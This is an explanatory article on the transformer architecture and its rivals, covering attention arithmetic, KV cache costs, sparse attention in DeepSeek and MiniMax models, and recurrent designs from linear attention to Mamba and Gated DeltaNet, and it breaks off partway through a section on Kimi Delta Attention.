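# Can anything displace the transformer? Rival AI architectures and the record of challengers to dominant computing technologies

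## What a transformer does, what it costs, and what displacing it could mean

The transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences such as text, and nearly all large language models use it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, where it soon displaced the recurrent networks that had led the field. Its central operation, attention, gives the model direct access to all the preceding text at every point. Attention requires more computation as the text gets longer, and researchers have been proposing more efficient designs for almost as long as the transformer has existed. There are roughly four views on where this leads: the transformer keeps its place, designs with a fixed-size memory replace it, hybrids of the two take over, or something more radical succeeds it.

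### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts by looking up the vectors for its input. These then pass through a stack in which two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers work on each position by itself, with the same weights everywhere. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector for "bank" gradually picks up whatever the context contributes about rivers or money. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. (Developers usually count an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it as one, so a "62-layer" model has 62 of each.)

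Training on trillions of tokens of existing text adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. At inference, when the finished model produces text, the weights stay fixed and only the vectors change.

### One attention layer, step by step

An attention layer begins by multiplying each token's vector by three weight matrices, which yields three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much each earlier token counts. Values supply the content that flows from one position to another. For the token at position $t$, the layer

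1. takes the dot product of the query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to and including position $t$ (multiply the matching numbers, add up the results), which gives one score per token;
2. divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key;
3. applies the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that sum to one;
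4. multiplies each value $v_i$ by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, the output for that token is

$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values of a whole text into matrices and write the operation in one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

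AI Engineer's *Transformers and Attention* illustrates the arithmetic with two tokens that have values [2, 0] and [0, 4] and equal scores. The weights are then 0.5 each, and the output is [1, 2]. Raising the first score by one shifts the weights to about 0.73 and 0.27, which moves the output to about [1.46, 1.08]. Every token contributes to the output, and the scores determine how much.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from spreading out as keys get longer. If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With long keys, the raw scores would therefore vary widely, and the softmax would put almost all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves training with extremely small gradients, the signals that determine how each of the model's parameters should change.

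A single weighted average blurs different kinds of information, so the layer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own weight matrices, and the layer combines their outputs. The original model had eight heads per layer, with 64 numbers in each key. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight is exactly zero. This original form, which compares each token with every earlier one, is usually called full attention.

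### Why training runs in parallel and generation does not

During training, the whole text is available from the start. A passage of 1,000 tokens provides nearly 1,000 next-token predictions to learn from, and the mask hides from each prediction the token it has to predict. A layer can therefore work on all the predictions at once in a few large matrix multiplications, the operation graphics processors do best.

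A classic recurrent network cannot process all the tokens in a text at once. It carries a memory from token to token, and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the memory at each position depends on the one before, so the network has to work through the text in order however many processors are available. Newer recurrent designs avoid this limit. Parallel training was a large part of the original case for the transformer. The larger of the two models that Vaswani and colleagues trained took 3.5 days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, the standard translation score.

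Even a transformer generates text one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. It can still process a user's prompt in parallel, since the whole prompt is available from the start.

Because the mask stops later tokens from influencing earlier ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change once the model has computed them. The model can store them in the KV cache and reuse them. Each new token adds one set of keys and values to the cache in every attention layer, and the model then uses the token's queries to attend to everything in the cache.

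### Two costs that grow with the text

The first cost is arithmetic. The token at position $t$ needs $t$ comparisons, counting the one with itself, so a text of $N$ tokens needs

$$1+2+\dots+N=\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

comparisons in each head. Four tokens need 10 and eight need 36. For long texts, doubling the length multiplies the number by about four. The rest of the model's work only doubles.

This hardly mattered in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that, for a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, an attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$. Attention therefore takes less computation when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers. The vectors in their base model had 512 numbers, and a sentence to be translated was usually far shorter than 512 tokens. For very long inputs, they suggested limiting attention to nearby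 tokens.

Inputs did become very long. MiniMax-M2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has vectors of 3,072 numbers and accepts up to 196,608 tokens (listed as "192K" in its documentation), so its maximum input has 64 times as many tokens as each vector has numbers. It is a convenient example because MiniMax (2026) reports full attention in all 62 layers, with 48 query heads in each. A full window contains about 19.3 billion pairs of tokens, which requires roughly 57.5 trillion dot products across all heads and layers.

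Attention takes up a growing share of the model's arithmetic as the text gets longer. For each token, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) counts about two operations per active weight, plus four per head for each number in a key, repeated for every earlier token. With M2's dimensions, attention needs more arithmetic than the rest of the model beyond about 13,000 tokens, and about 15 times as much for the last token of a full window. FlashAttention, a widely used program for running attention on graphics processors, avoids storing the full grid of scores but makes the same number of comparisons.

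The second cost is memory. The KV cache grows in proportion to the text, and its size follows directly from the model's shape:

$$\text{bytes}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head size}\times\text{bytes per number}\times\text{tokens}.$$

The 2 stands for keys and values. M2 has 8 key-value heads per layer, and its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, gives a head size of 128. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, each token takes $2\times62\times8\times128\times2=253{,}952$ bytes, or about 0.25 MB. A full window takes about 50 GB for a single conversation, while an Nvidia H100, a standard data-center processor, has 80 GB of memory. In M2, each group of six query heads already shares one set of keys and values. Without that sharing, the cache would need about 300 GB.

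The cache takes up time as well as space, because the model must read it again for every token it generates. By Singh's figures, generating text for one user involves about one operation for each byte of weights fetched from memory, while an H100 could perform about 295 in the time that the fetch takes, so the processor is mostly idle. When the system serves many users at once, one read of the weights serves them all, but each user has a separate cache. The cache accounts for little of the reading when texts are short. For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) puts the cache at 0.5% of all memory reads at 512 tokens and 24.2% at 32K. In M2, with weights stored at 8 bits and one user, cache reads would exceed weight reads at around 39,000 tokens.

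Developers have found several ways to shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed vector of 576 numbers per layer in place of full keys and values. Qwen3.6-27B keeps full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). The other 48 have a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates at each token. The models in the table below differ considerably in size, so the table shows the range of cache sizes, not which design is best.

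| Model | Layers with a KV cache | Cache per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80 of 80 | 327,680 bytes | 32.8 GB |
| MiniMax-M2 | 62 of 62 | 253,952 bytes | 25.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60 of 60 | 69,120 bytes | 6.9 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 64 | 65,536 bytes | 6.6 GB |

In all four, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. A layer with a recurrent state avoids both problems, since its memory is the same size after a hundred tokens or a million. But the model can no longer look up an individual earlier token and has only what the state has retained.

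### Which parts a successor could replace

A transformer combines several design choices that can be used separately. Most challengers aim to replace the attention layer, where compute per token and memory use both grow with the length of the input.

The feed-forward layer has already changed a great deal, but few people would say that this displaced the transformer. In M2, each feed-forward layer is a mixture of experts. It consists of 256 small networks called experts, with a router that sends each token to eight of them. Only 9.8 billion of the model's 229.9 billion weights are active for any one token.

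Diffusion language models could also replace token-by-token generation. They start from a masked or noisy stretch of text and refine many positions together, often using ordinary transformer layers. Later versions of M2 take a much smaller step in that direction. Three add-on modules draft upcoming tokens and the main model checks the drafts in a single pass, which saves time without changing output quality.

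The training method can also be separated from the architecture. BERT, a Google model from 2018, used transformer layers but learned to fill in missing tokens using the context on both sides. Many fixed-memory designs instead keep next-token prediction and discard attention.

### Three senses of displacement

Displacement in the strongest sense would mean that attention disappears from the leading models. This has not happened among models whose developers publish the design. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven high-performing open-weight models in September 2026, and all eleven could still retrieve individual earlier tokens.

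Displacement in a weaker sense would leave attention as a minority component. Of the same eleven models, only K2-Horizon has full attention in every layer. MiniMax's next model, M3, keeps full attention in three layers and in the other 57 uses sparse attention, which compares each token with a selected subset of earlier ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, replaces about three quarters of its attention layers with linear attention, a variant that drops the softmax and can run on a recurrent state.

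Whether such a model is still a transformer depends on the definition, and people have staked money or reputation on different ones. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. According to a trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that mirrors the bet, Rush counts a mixture of experts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. It is unclear from the bet's wording whether hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent layers, also count. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* required a successor to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks.

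Other markets define a transformer differently. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts any model in which attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between tokens, so a model with no softmax attention and no KV cache could qualify. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* can count a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as a new architecture. Kimi K3 would be a transformer under the first rule and a candidate successor under the second. The share of layers that still keep a growing cache is a better guide to a model's cost than whether it is called a transformer.

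In the third sense, another design could displace transformers in some markets while they keep the rest. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, think a challenge to pure-attention transformers is most plausible in specialized domains and on edge devices such as phones, where memory is scarce. Such a success could be commercially important and still leave the transformer dominant overall. Manifold's question *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, for instance, requires transformers to lose most of four fields: language, vision, multimodal learning and time-series forecasting. A design that took over every phone would not meet that test if the large models in data centers remained transformers.

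## The case that the transformer will keep its place

Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's eight inventors, defended it in a public debate in San Francisco on May 5, 2026. He argued that attention is a simple memory that keeps scaling, and that many of its supposed limits are engineering problems. His position is a good statement of the case for the transformer. Pathway, which develops a rival architecture called Dragon Hatchling, organized the debate, and its chief executive was one of the two moderators. The event page, Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), listed three speakers for the other side: Adrian Kosowski of Pathway, Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Llion Jones of Sakana AI, another of the transformer's inventors. It also said that an applause meter would pick the winner, though applause is poor evidence of who is right.

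Attention works as a simple memory in which the model keeps everything and selects what matters only when it needs it. A name on page 3 of a contract may be irrelevant for 200 pages and then determine what a clause means. A model with a fixed-size memory has to select whether to keep the name before it reaches the clause. Defenders of the transformer accept that attention needs a lot of computing resources for long texts, but reply that engineers have already reduced this need many times over while keeping the model's ability to look back at earlier text. Kaiser's test for a successor is a better scaling slope, meaning results that improve faster as models grow.

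Kaiser does not think that everything is an engineering problem. In *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he was enthusiastic about what transformers already do for his own research but unsure whether they can generalize the way people do. Reducing the compute that attention needs would not resolve that doubt.

### How the transformer absorbs its rivals' gains

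A challenger usually offers a saving, such as using less memory or making fewer comparisons. If developers can get most of that saving by modifying attention, they have less reason to switch, since switching would still require new software and new training recipes and risk a failed training run. A challenger therefore has to beat contemporary transformers, which are much cheaper to run than the 2017 version.

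The most common of these modifications is grouped-query attention, which MiniMax-M2 uses and in which query heads share keys and values. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads, which makes its cache one-sixteenth the size it would be without sharing. Each head still has its own queries, so different heads can attend to different things. The number of comparisons does not change, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) points out that the computation remains quadratic.

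Multi-head latent attention is the compression that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeek-V2. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes the result as a low-rank latent cache. Every head's key is a matrix times the token's compressed vector $c$, so $k=Uc$. The model never has to write the keys out in full, because

$$q\cdot(Uc)=(U^{\top}q)\cdot c.$$

The model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. The same method works for values. A small extra part of each entry encodes position. *HISA* (2026) reports that all query heads in DeepSeek-V3.2 share a single latent entry per token.

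A mixture of experts, as in MiniMax-M2, reduces the arithmetic in the feed-forward layers but does not change attention. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. A few experts can end up with most of the tokens, and M2 counters this with a learnable bias for each expert, VentureBeat reports. Google researchers tried a large mixture of experts inside a recurrent network in 2017, before the technique was adopted in transformers, and rival architectures can use it just as well.

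### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The modifications to attention described so far leave the number of comparisons as it was. DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces it. DeepSeek added the mechanism to an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and described the result in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For each token, an attention layer now

1. compares a few small "index queries" with one short "index key" for every earlier token;
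2. combines the results into a single score per earlier token;
3. selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores;
4. runs ordinary softmax attention on the latent vectors of those tokens and ignores the rest.

DeepSeek calls the part that does the scoring the lightning indexer. The score of an earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$ is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s),$$

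where $j$ runs over the indexer's heads, the weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The indexer is cheap because it has few heads and can work with 8-bit numbers. Over a full text of 128K tokens, the main attention makes about 32 times fewer comparisons than before.

The indexer has to learn what to select, but the usual training signal does not reach it, because picking the top 2,048 is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient. DeepSeek therefore trained it to imitate full attention. During a warm-up of 2.1 billion tokens, DeepSeek kept full attention on, froze all weights except the indexer's, and trained the indexer to match the distribution of attention weights summed over all heads. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens. V3.2 is thus a retrofit, made by training an existing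 transformer further to convert it to a different design.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long tasks. The sparse model, an experimental version of V3.2, received the same post-training as its predecessor and got a similar rating on ChatbotArena, where users vote between anonymous answers. It scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. Sparsity probably didn't cause that gain, because the sparse model had also trained on almost a trillion additional tokens. But the results suggest that the model could ignore most of a long text at each step without getting noticeably worse.

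DeepSeek reports a significant speedup for long texts. It based its cost estimates on the service it runs, using Nvidia H800 processors at a rental price of $2 per hour. For short prompts, it uses a masked version of ordinary attention, which is more efficient for them, so the savings are mainly on long texts.

The indexer's computation and the KV cache still grow with context length. The indexer scores every earlier token in every layer, so its work remains quadratic, and *IndexCache* (2026) reports that this becomes a significant fraction of attention computation at long context lengths. The model also has to keep the whole KV cache, because any token might be selected later. Researchers are already reducing the indexer's work with the kind of engineering Kaiser has in mind. *IndexCache* reuses one layer's selection in other layers, and *HISA* replaces the full scan with a hierarchical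 search.

### DeepSeek-V4 compresses before it selects

The next generation reduces the cache as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that keep the transformer architecture but interleave two new kinds of attention. Compressed sparse attention uses learned weights to merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one, then uses the indexer to select among the merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges far more tokens into each entry and skips the selection, so each token attends to every merged entry. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because a token could not otherwise attend to its neighbors in an unfinished block. DeepSeek calls the combination "hybrid attention", but unlike hybrids that mix attention with recurrence, it has no layers with a recurrent state.

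According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of the smaller model, V4-Flash, select 512 merged entries per token, and 20 layers compress the text more heavily, merging every 128 tokens into one entry. Those 20 layers reduce a million tokens to about 8,000 entries, few enough for the model to compare each token with them directly. The number of entries still doubles when the text doubles.

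DeepSeek estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The V4 cache is about 2% the size of the cache of a conventional model with grouped-query attention, eight key-value heads and 16-bit numbers. Some of the savings come from storing numbers at lower precision, which any architecture could do.

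V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, with fewer active weights. But DeepSeek also changed the optimizer and the connections between layers, so the comparison cannot isolate the new attention's effect on quality. It does show that a model can be strong despite heavy compression. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best proprietary models.

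V4 is mixed evidence for attention. Its heavily compressed layers can retrieve only a blend of the 128 tokens in a distant block, not a single token, which is close to what advocates of fixed-size memories propose. A defender would answer that the other layers select at a much finer grain. DeepSeek has since continued to develop compressed sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a 40-layer model in which two layers use sliding-window attention and the rest use a second version of compressed sparse attention, with a hierarchical indexer.

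### MiniMax M3 at a million tokens

MiniMax is an informative case because it had tried efficient alternatives to full attention for M2 and then gone back. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that on May 26, 2026, the company's head of research and development posted a diagram of a new mechanism, MiniMax Sparse Attention. According to the diagram, it would read a prompt 9.7 times faster and generate text 15.6 times faster at one million tokens. The model that followed, M3, has about 428 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. On its model card, MiniMax rounds the gains over M2 down to 9 and 15 times. At launch, MiniMax reported that M3 beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test.

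The mechanism resembles DeepSeek's but selects blocks of tokens. An index branch scores all earlier tokens, gives each block of 128 tokens its highest token score, and picks 16 blocks, always including the current one. Attention then runs on at most 2,048 tokens. Each group of query heads makes its own selection, and the keys and values stay uncompressed, so the cache does not shrink.

Lai and colleagues at MiniMax tested this more cleanly than DeepSeek could with V4. They trained three models of 109 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens each, changing only the attention. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

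| Benchmark | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 75.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| RULER, 32K tokens (retrieval) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model that was sparse from the start compares very well with full attention. The converted one scores a few points lower on some tests, though three points on HumanEval are only about five of its 164 problems. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 45.93 on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, and 72.12 on RULER, compared with 46.53 and 72.00 for full attention. Both tests used 128K tokens, an eighth of the length at which MiniMax advertises its speed. Lai and colleagues list closing a remaining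 gap in long-context retrieval as future work.

At one million tokens, the paper reports speedups of 14.2 times for reading and 7.6 times for generation, while the announcement gives 9.7 and 15.6. The figures differ because the announcement compares M3 with M2, while the paper compares two versions of the same model. M2 has 48 query heads per layer and the test model has 64, so M2 had less arithmetic to save in reading. M2 also has eight key-value heads to the test model's four, so each layer had twice as much cache to read during generation. The paper's figures are the better guide to how much sparse attention contributes.

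VentureBeat described the new design as sub-quadratic. The cost formula that Lai and colleagues give does not bear this out. For a text of $N$ tokens, full attention and the sparse version require

$$F_{\text{full}}=2H_q d_h N^2,\qquad F_{\text{sparse}}=H_{kv}\,d_{\text{idx}}N^2+4H_q d_h N\cdot 2048$$

operations per layer, where $H_q$ and $H_{kv}$ are the numbers of query and key-value heads, $d_h$ is the head size and $d_{\text{idx}}$ the size of an index vector. The first term of $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the index branch, and it still grows with the square of the length. The paper reports a 28.4-fold saving in arithmetic at one million tokens, which the formula reproduces if index vectors have 128 numbers. On that assumption, the index branch accounts for almost 90% of the attention arithmetic that remains, and the saving can never exceed 32-fold, however long the text.

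Generation has a similar limit. For each earlier token, full attention in the test model reads $2\times4\times128=1{,}024$ numbers per layer, and the index branch reads 128. The gain from reading less memory therefore can't exceed a factor of eight, which is close to the 7.6 that MiniMax measured.

So this kind of sparse attention greatly reduces the amount of attention arithmetic, but the arithmetic still grows with the square of the window's length. A million-token window is about 5.3 times as long as M2's, which multiplies the arithmetic by about 28 ($5.3^2$) and cancels the entire reduction. With the test model's dimensions, reading a full million tokens with sparse attention takes about as much attention arithmetic as reading M2's 196,608 tokens with full attention. A defender of the transformer can fairly call that a success, since users got a window five times as long. Repeating it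 at ten million tokens would require reducing the indexer's computation further, for example with the hierarchical searches that DeepSeek has begun to use.

### The bitter lesson

A more general argument for betting on attention rests on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Reviewing 70 years of AI research, Sutton wrote that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while and then held progress back. Methods that could use ever more computation, above all search and learning, eventually worked better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

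Applied to architectures, the lesson seems to favor attention because attention builds in so few assumptions. Any token can draw on any earlier one, and training determines which connections matter. A sliding window builds in the assumption that nearby text matters most, and a fixed-size memory builds in the assumption that a summary of that size is enough. On this view, researchers who design cleverer memories are repeating the old mistake and should wait for cheaper computation instead. Even sparse attention follows the pattern to some extent, because the model learns what to select, although people set the block size and the number of selected tokens, partly to suit the processors.

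The record of published models is consistent with this. The eleven leading models can all still retrieve individual tokens. Tan and colleagues also compiled 59 releases from 14 model families and found that designs have become more varied. They caution that such a record cannot show that a model was good because of its attention design. Developers with the most computing power mostly chose attention, and their models might have been strong with another design. Attention also had the advantage of suiting the available processors.

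The argument is weakest where it moves from "general methods that scale" to "attention". Sutton's bitter lesson favors whatever method makes the best use of growing computation, which need not be attention. In 2017, recurrent networks were the established general-purpose learners for text, and the transformer overtook them because it could train in parallel and so use more computation. Another design could likewise overtake the transformer. If its results improved faster with each additional unit of computation, both the bitter lesson and Kaiser's own test would favor it over the transformer.

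## The case for a fixed-size memory in place of attention

The best-developed alternatives to attention replace the KV cache with a recurrent state. Two lines of research led to these designs, one that removed the softmax from attention and another that started from control theory. By 2024 the two had reached nearly the same formula. Most work since then has concerned what the model should write to the state and erase from it.

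### Linear attention

Full attention has to keep every key because the softmax ties each key to the query. The weight $\exp(q\cdot k)$ depends on both at once, so the model can't add up its past before it knows the query. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, got around this by choosing a different weight. They pass each query and each key separately through a simple function $\phi$ that makes all entries positive, and use the dot product of the results. The weighted sum of values can then be reordered:

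$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,\big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(q_t)\big)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}\Big)\,\phi(q_t).$$

Computing the left side requires a score for every earlier token. On the right, the sum in brackets doesn't contain the query, so the model can build it up one token at a time and apply each query to the running total. The result is the same, but the total work grows in proportion to the text's length. Katharopoulos and colleagues also keep a running sum of the keys and divide by it, so the weights still add up to one.

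Later versions usually drop both $\phi$ and the division, which leaves

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t\,q_t.$$

The state $S_t$ is a matrix with a row for each number in a value and a column for each number in a key. The term $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is the matrix of products of each number in the value with each number in the key. Multiplying the state by a stored key gives back that key's value exactly if the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another.

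Linear attention computes something different from full attention, because a function $\phi$ that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely many entries in its output. Katharopoulos and colleagues nevertheless reported quality similar to a transformer's in image generation and speech recognition, and generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. The speedup would be smaller against a current transformer, because they assumed that the transformer recomputes attention for all earlier tokens at every step, which a KV cache makes unnecessary.

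Language was harder. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write that plain linear attention trails transformers in language modeling by a large margin. One reason is that its formula only adds to the state, so old and new information pile up in the same matrix.

### State-space models, from S4 to Mamba-3

State-space models come from the mathematics of physical systems that change continuously, such as a circuit responding to a signal. An input $x$ pushes on a hidden state $h$, which also decays or oscillates by itself, and the output is a reading of that state. To apply this to text, researchers convert the continuous equation into one step per token. In the form that Mamba uses, the step is

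$$h_t=e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}+(\Delta_t x_t)\,B_t,$$

where $A$ sets the decay, $B_t$ determines how the input enters the state and $\Delta_t$ is the size of the step. The output is the dot product of the state with another vector, $C_t$, which determines how the model reads it.

In S4, the model by Albert Gu and colleagues that popularized the approach, these quantities are the same at every token. Such a layer works well on signals like audio but cannot store a name while skipping a filler word. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token. With $A=-1$, a step of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and adds little of the new token. A step of 2 keeps about 14% and gives the new token 20 times as much weight. The model learns what step to use for each token. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits this change with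 narrowing the gap to attention on language.

Mamba-2 simplified the decay to a single number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 for the whole state. With several inputs side by side, and with $B$, $C$ and $x$ renamed key, query and value, its update is essentially

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

This is linear attention with a decay. Dao and Gu showed that the overlap extends to a large class of state-space models. Token $i$ contributes $v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_t)$ times every decay factor in between to the output at token $t$. The outputs for a whole text are therefore $(QK^{\top}\odot\Gamma)V$, where $\Gamma$ is a table of those accumulated decays and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Setting every $\alpha_t$ to 1 gives plain linear attention.

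*Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) offers practical evidence that these mechanisms are closely related. The models it introduces can switch mid-text between full attention and a recurrent layer, and the two modes share more than 90% of their weights.

Mamba-2 was faster to train than Mamba but gave up some expressive power. Mamba-3, published in March 2026 with Gu and Dao as senior authors, makes three additions:

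- Each update also draws on the previous token's input, which follows from a more accurate way of turning the continuous equation into steps.
- The state can rotate as well as decay.
- Each head writes and reads several vectors at a time instead of one.

Rotation matters when a model has to keep track of something that changes. The simplest such task is parity, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. A model can solve it by rotating its state 180 degrees each time it reads a 1, which reverses the state's sign, something that multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can never do. On a parity test where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, Mamba-3 scored 100, Mamba-2 0.9, and Mamba-3 without rotation 2.3.

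The wider reads and writes are meant to use more of the GPU's computing capacity. During generation, a Mamba layer does only about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, far too few to keep an H100 busy. Writing four vectors at once raises the arithmetic up to fourfold without enlarging the state. In one of the paper's timings, this lengthened a generation step from 0.156 to 0.179 milliseconds. Training is slower too, since the released programs for this variant run about half as fast.

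### The delta rule

Linear attention only adds to its state, which causes retrieval errors when a key is repeated. Suppose the values are single numbers and the keys have two entries, so that the state is a row of two numbers. Storing the value 3 under the key (1, 0) gives the state (3, 0). If the model then adds the value 5 under the same key, the state becomes (8, 0), and reading it with that key returns the sum, 8, instead of either stored value.

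The delta rule, which dates from work by Bernard Widrow around 1960, first reads what the memory holds for the key and then writes only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The number $\beta_t$, which the model computes from the current token, sets how much of the correction to make. In the example, the memory returns 3 and the new value is 5, so a full step ($\beta_t=1$) adds 2. The state becomes (5, 0), so the key now returns 5.

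Correcting the value stored under one key can still damage the value stored under another. For example, the memory might again be in the state (3, 0) when it has to store the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one but partly overlaps with (1, 0). The memory returns $3\times0.6=1.8$ for the new key, so the correction is $-0.8$. Multiplying it by the key gives $(-0.48,-0.64)$, and the state becomes $(2.52,-0.64)$. The new key now returns exactly 1, but the old key, (1, 0), returns 2.52 instead of 3.

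Plain addition would have done worse, returning 3.6 for the old key and 2.8 for the new one. The state $(3,-1)$ would return the correct values, 3 and 1, but the delta rule doesn't reach it because the model no longer has the first key and value to check against. Full attention would still have both in its cache.

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t-v_t\rVert^2$, which measures how badly the memory recalls the current pair, with $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. Such a layer is in effect a small model that keeps learning as it processes its input. Plain linear attention also follows a gradient, but of an objective with no minimum, so its state can grow without bound. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) uses this view to derive the whole family step by step.

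### Forgetting: Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

DeltaNet, the model that Imanol Schlag and colleagues built on this rule in 2021, can correct one association at a time but has no quick way to clear out a topic that the text has left behind. Mamba-2 has the opposite problem, since its decay weakens everything at once. Yang and colleagues combined the two in Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

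Here $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha_t=1$ this is the delta rule above, rearranged, and with $\alpha_t$ near 0 the model wipes its memory before writing.

A test by Yang and colleagues separates the two effects. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights and asked them to recall one item hidden in a long text. When the rest of the text was 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, the models had little else to store and mainly had to retain the item. DeltaNet recalled 98.8% of the items, while Mamba-2 recalled 30.4% because its decay had erased too much. When the surrounding text was 4,000 tokens of real essays, DeltaNet fell to 18.6% because its memory had filled up, and Mamba-2 recalled 56.2%. Gated DeltaNet recalled 91.8% with the filler and 92.2% with the essays, but fell to 29.6% on 8,000 tokens of essays, twice the length it had trained on.

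Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi K3, makes forgetting more selective. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replace the single decay factor with one for each entry of the key:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

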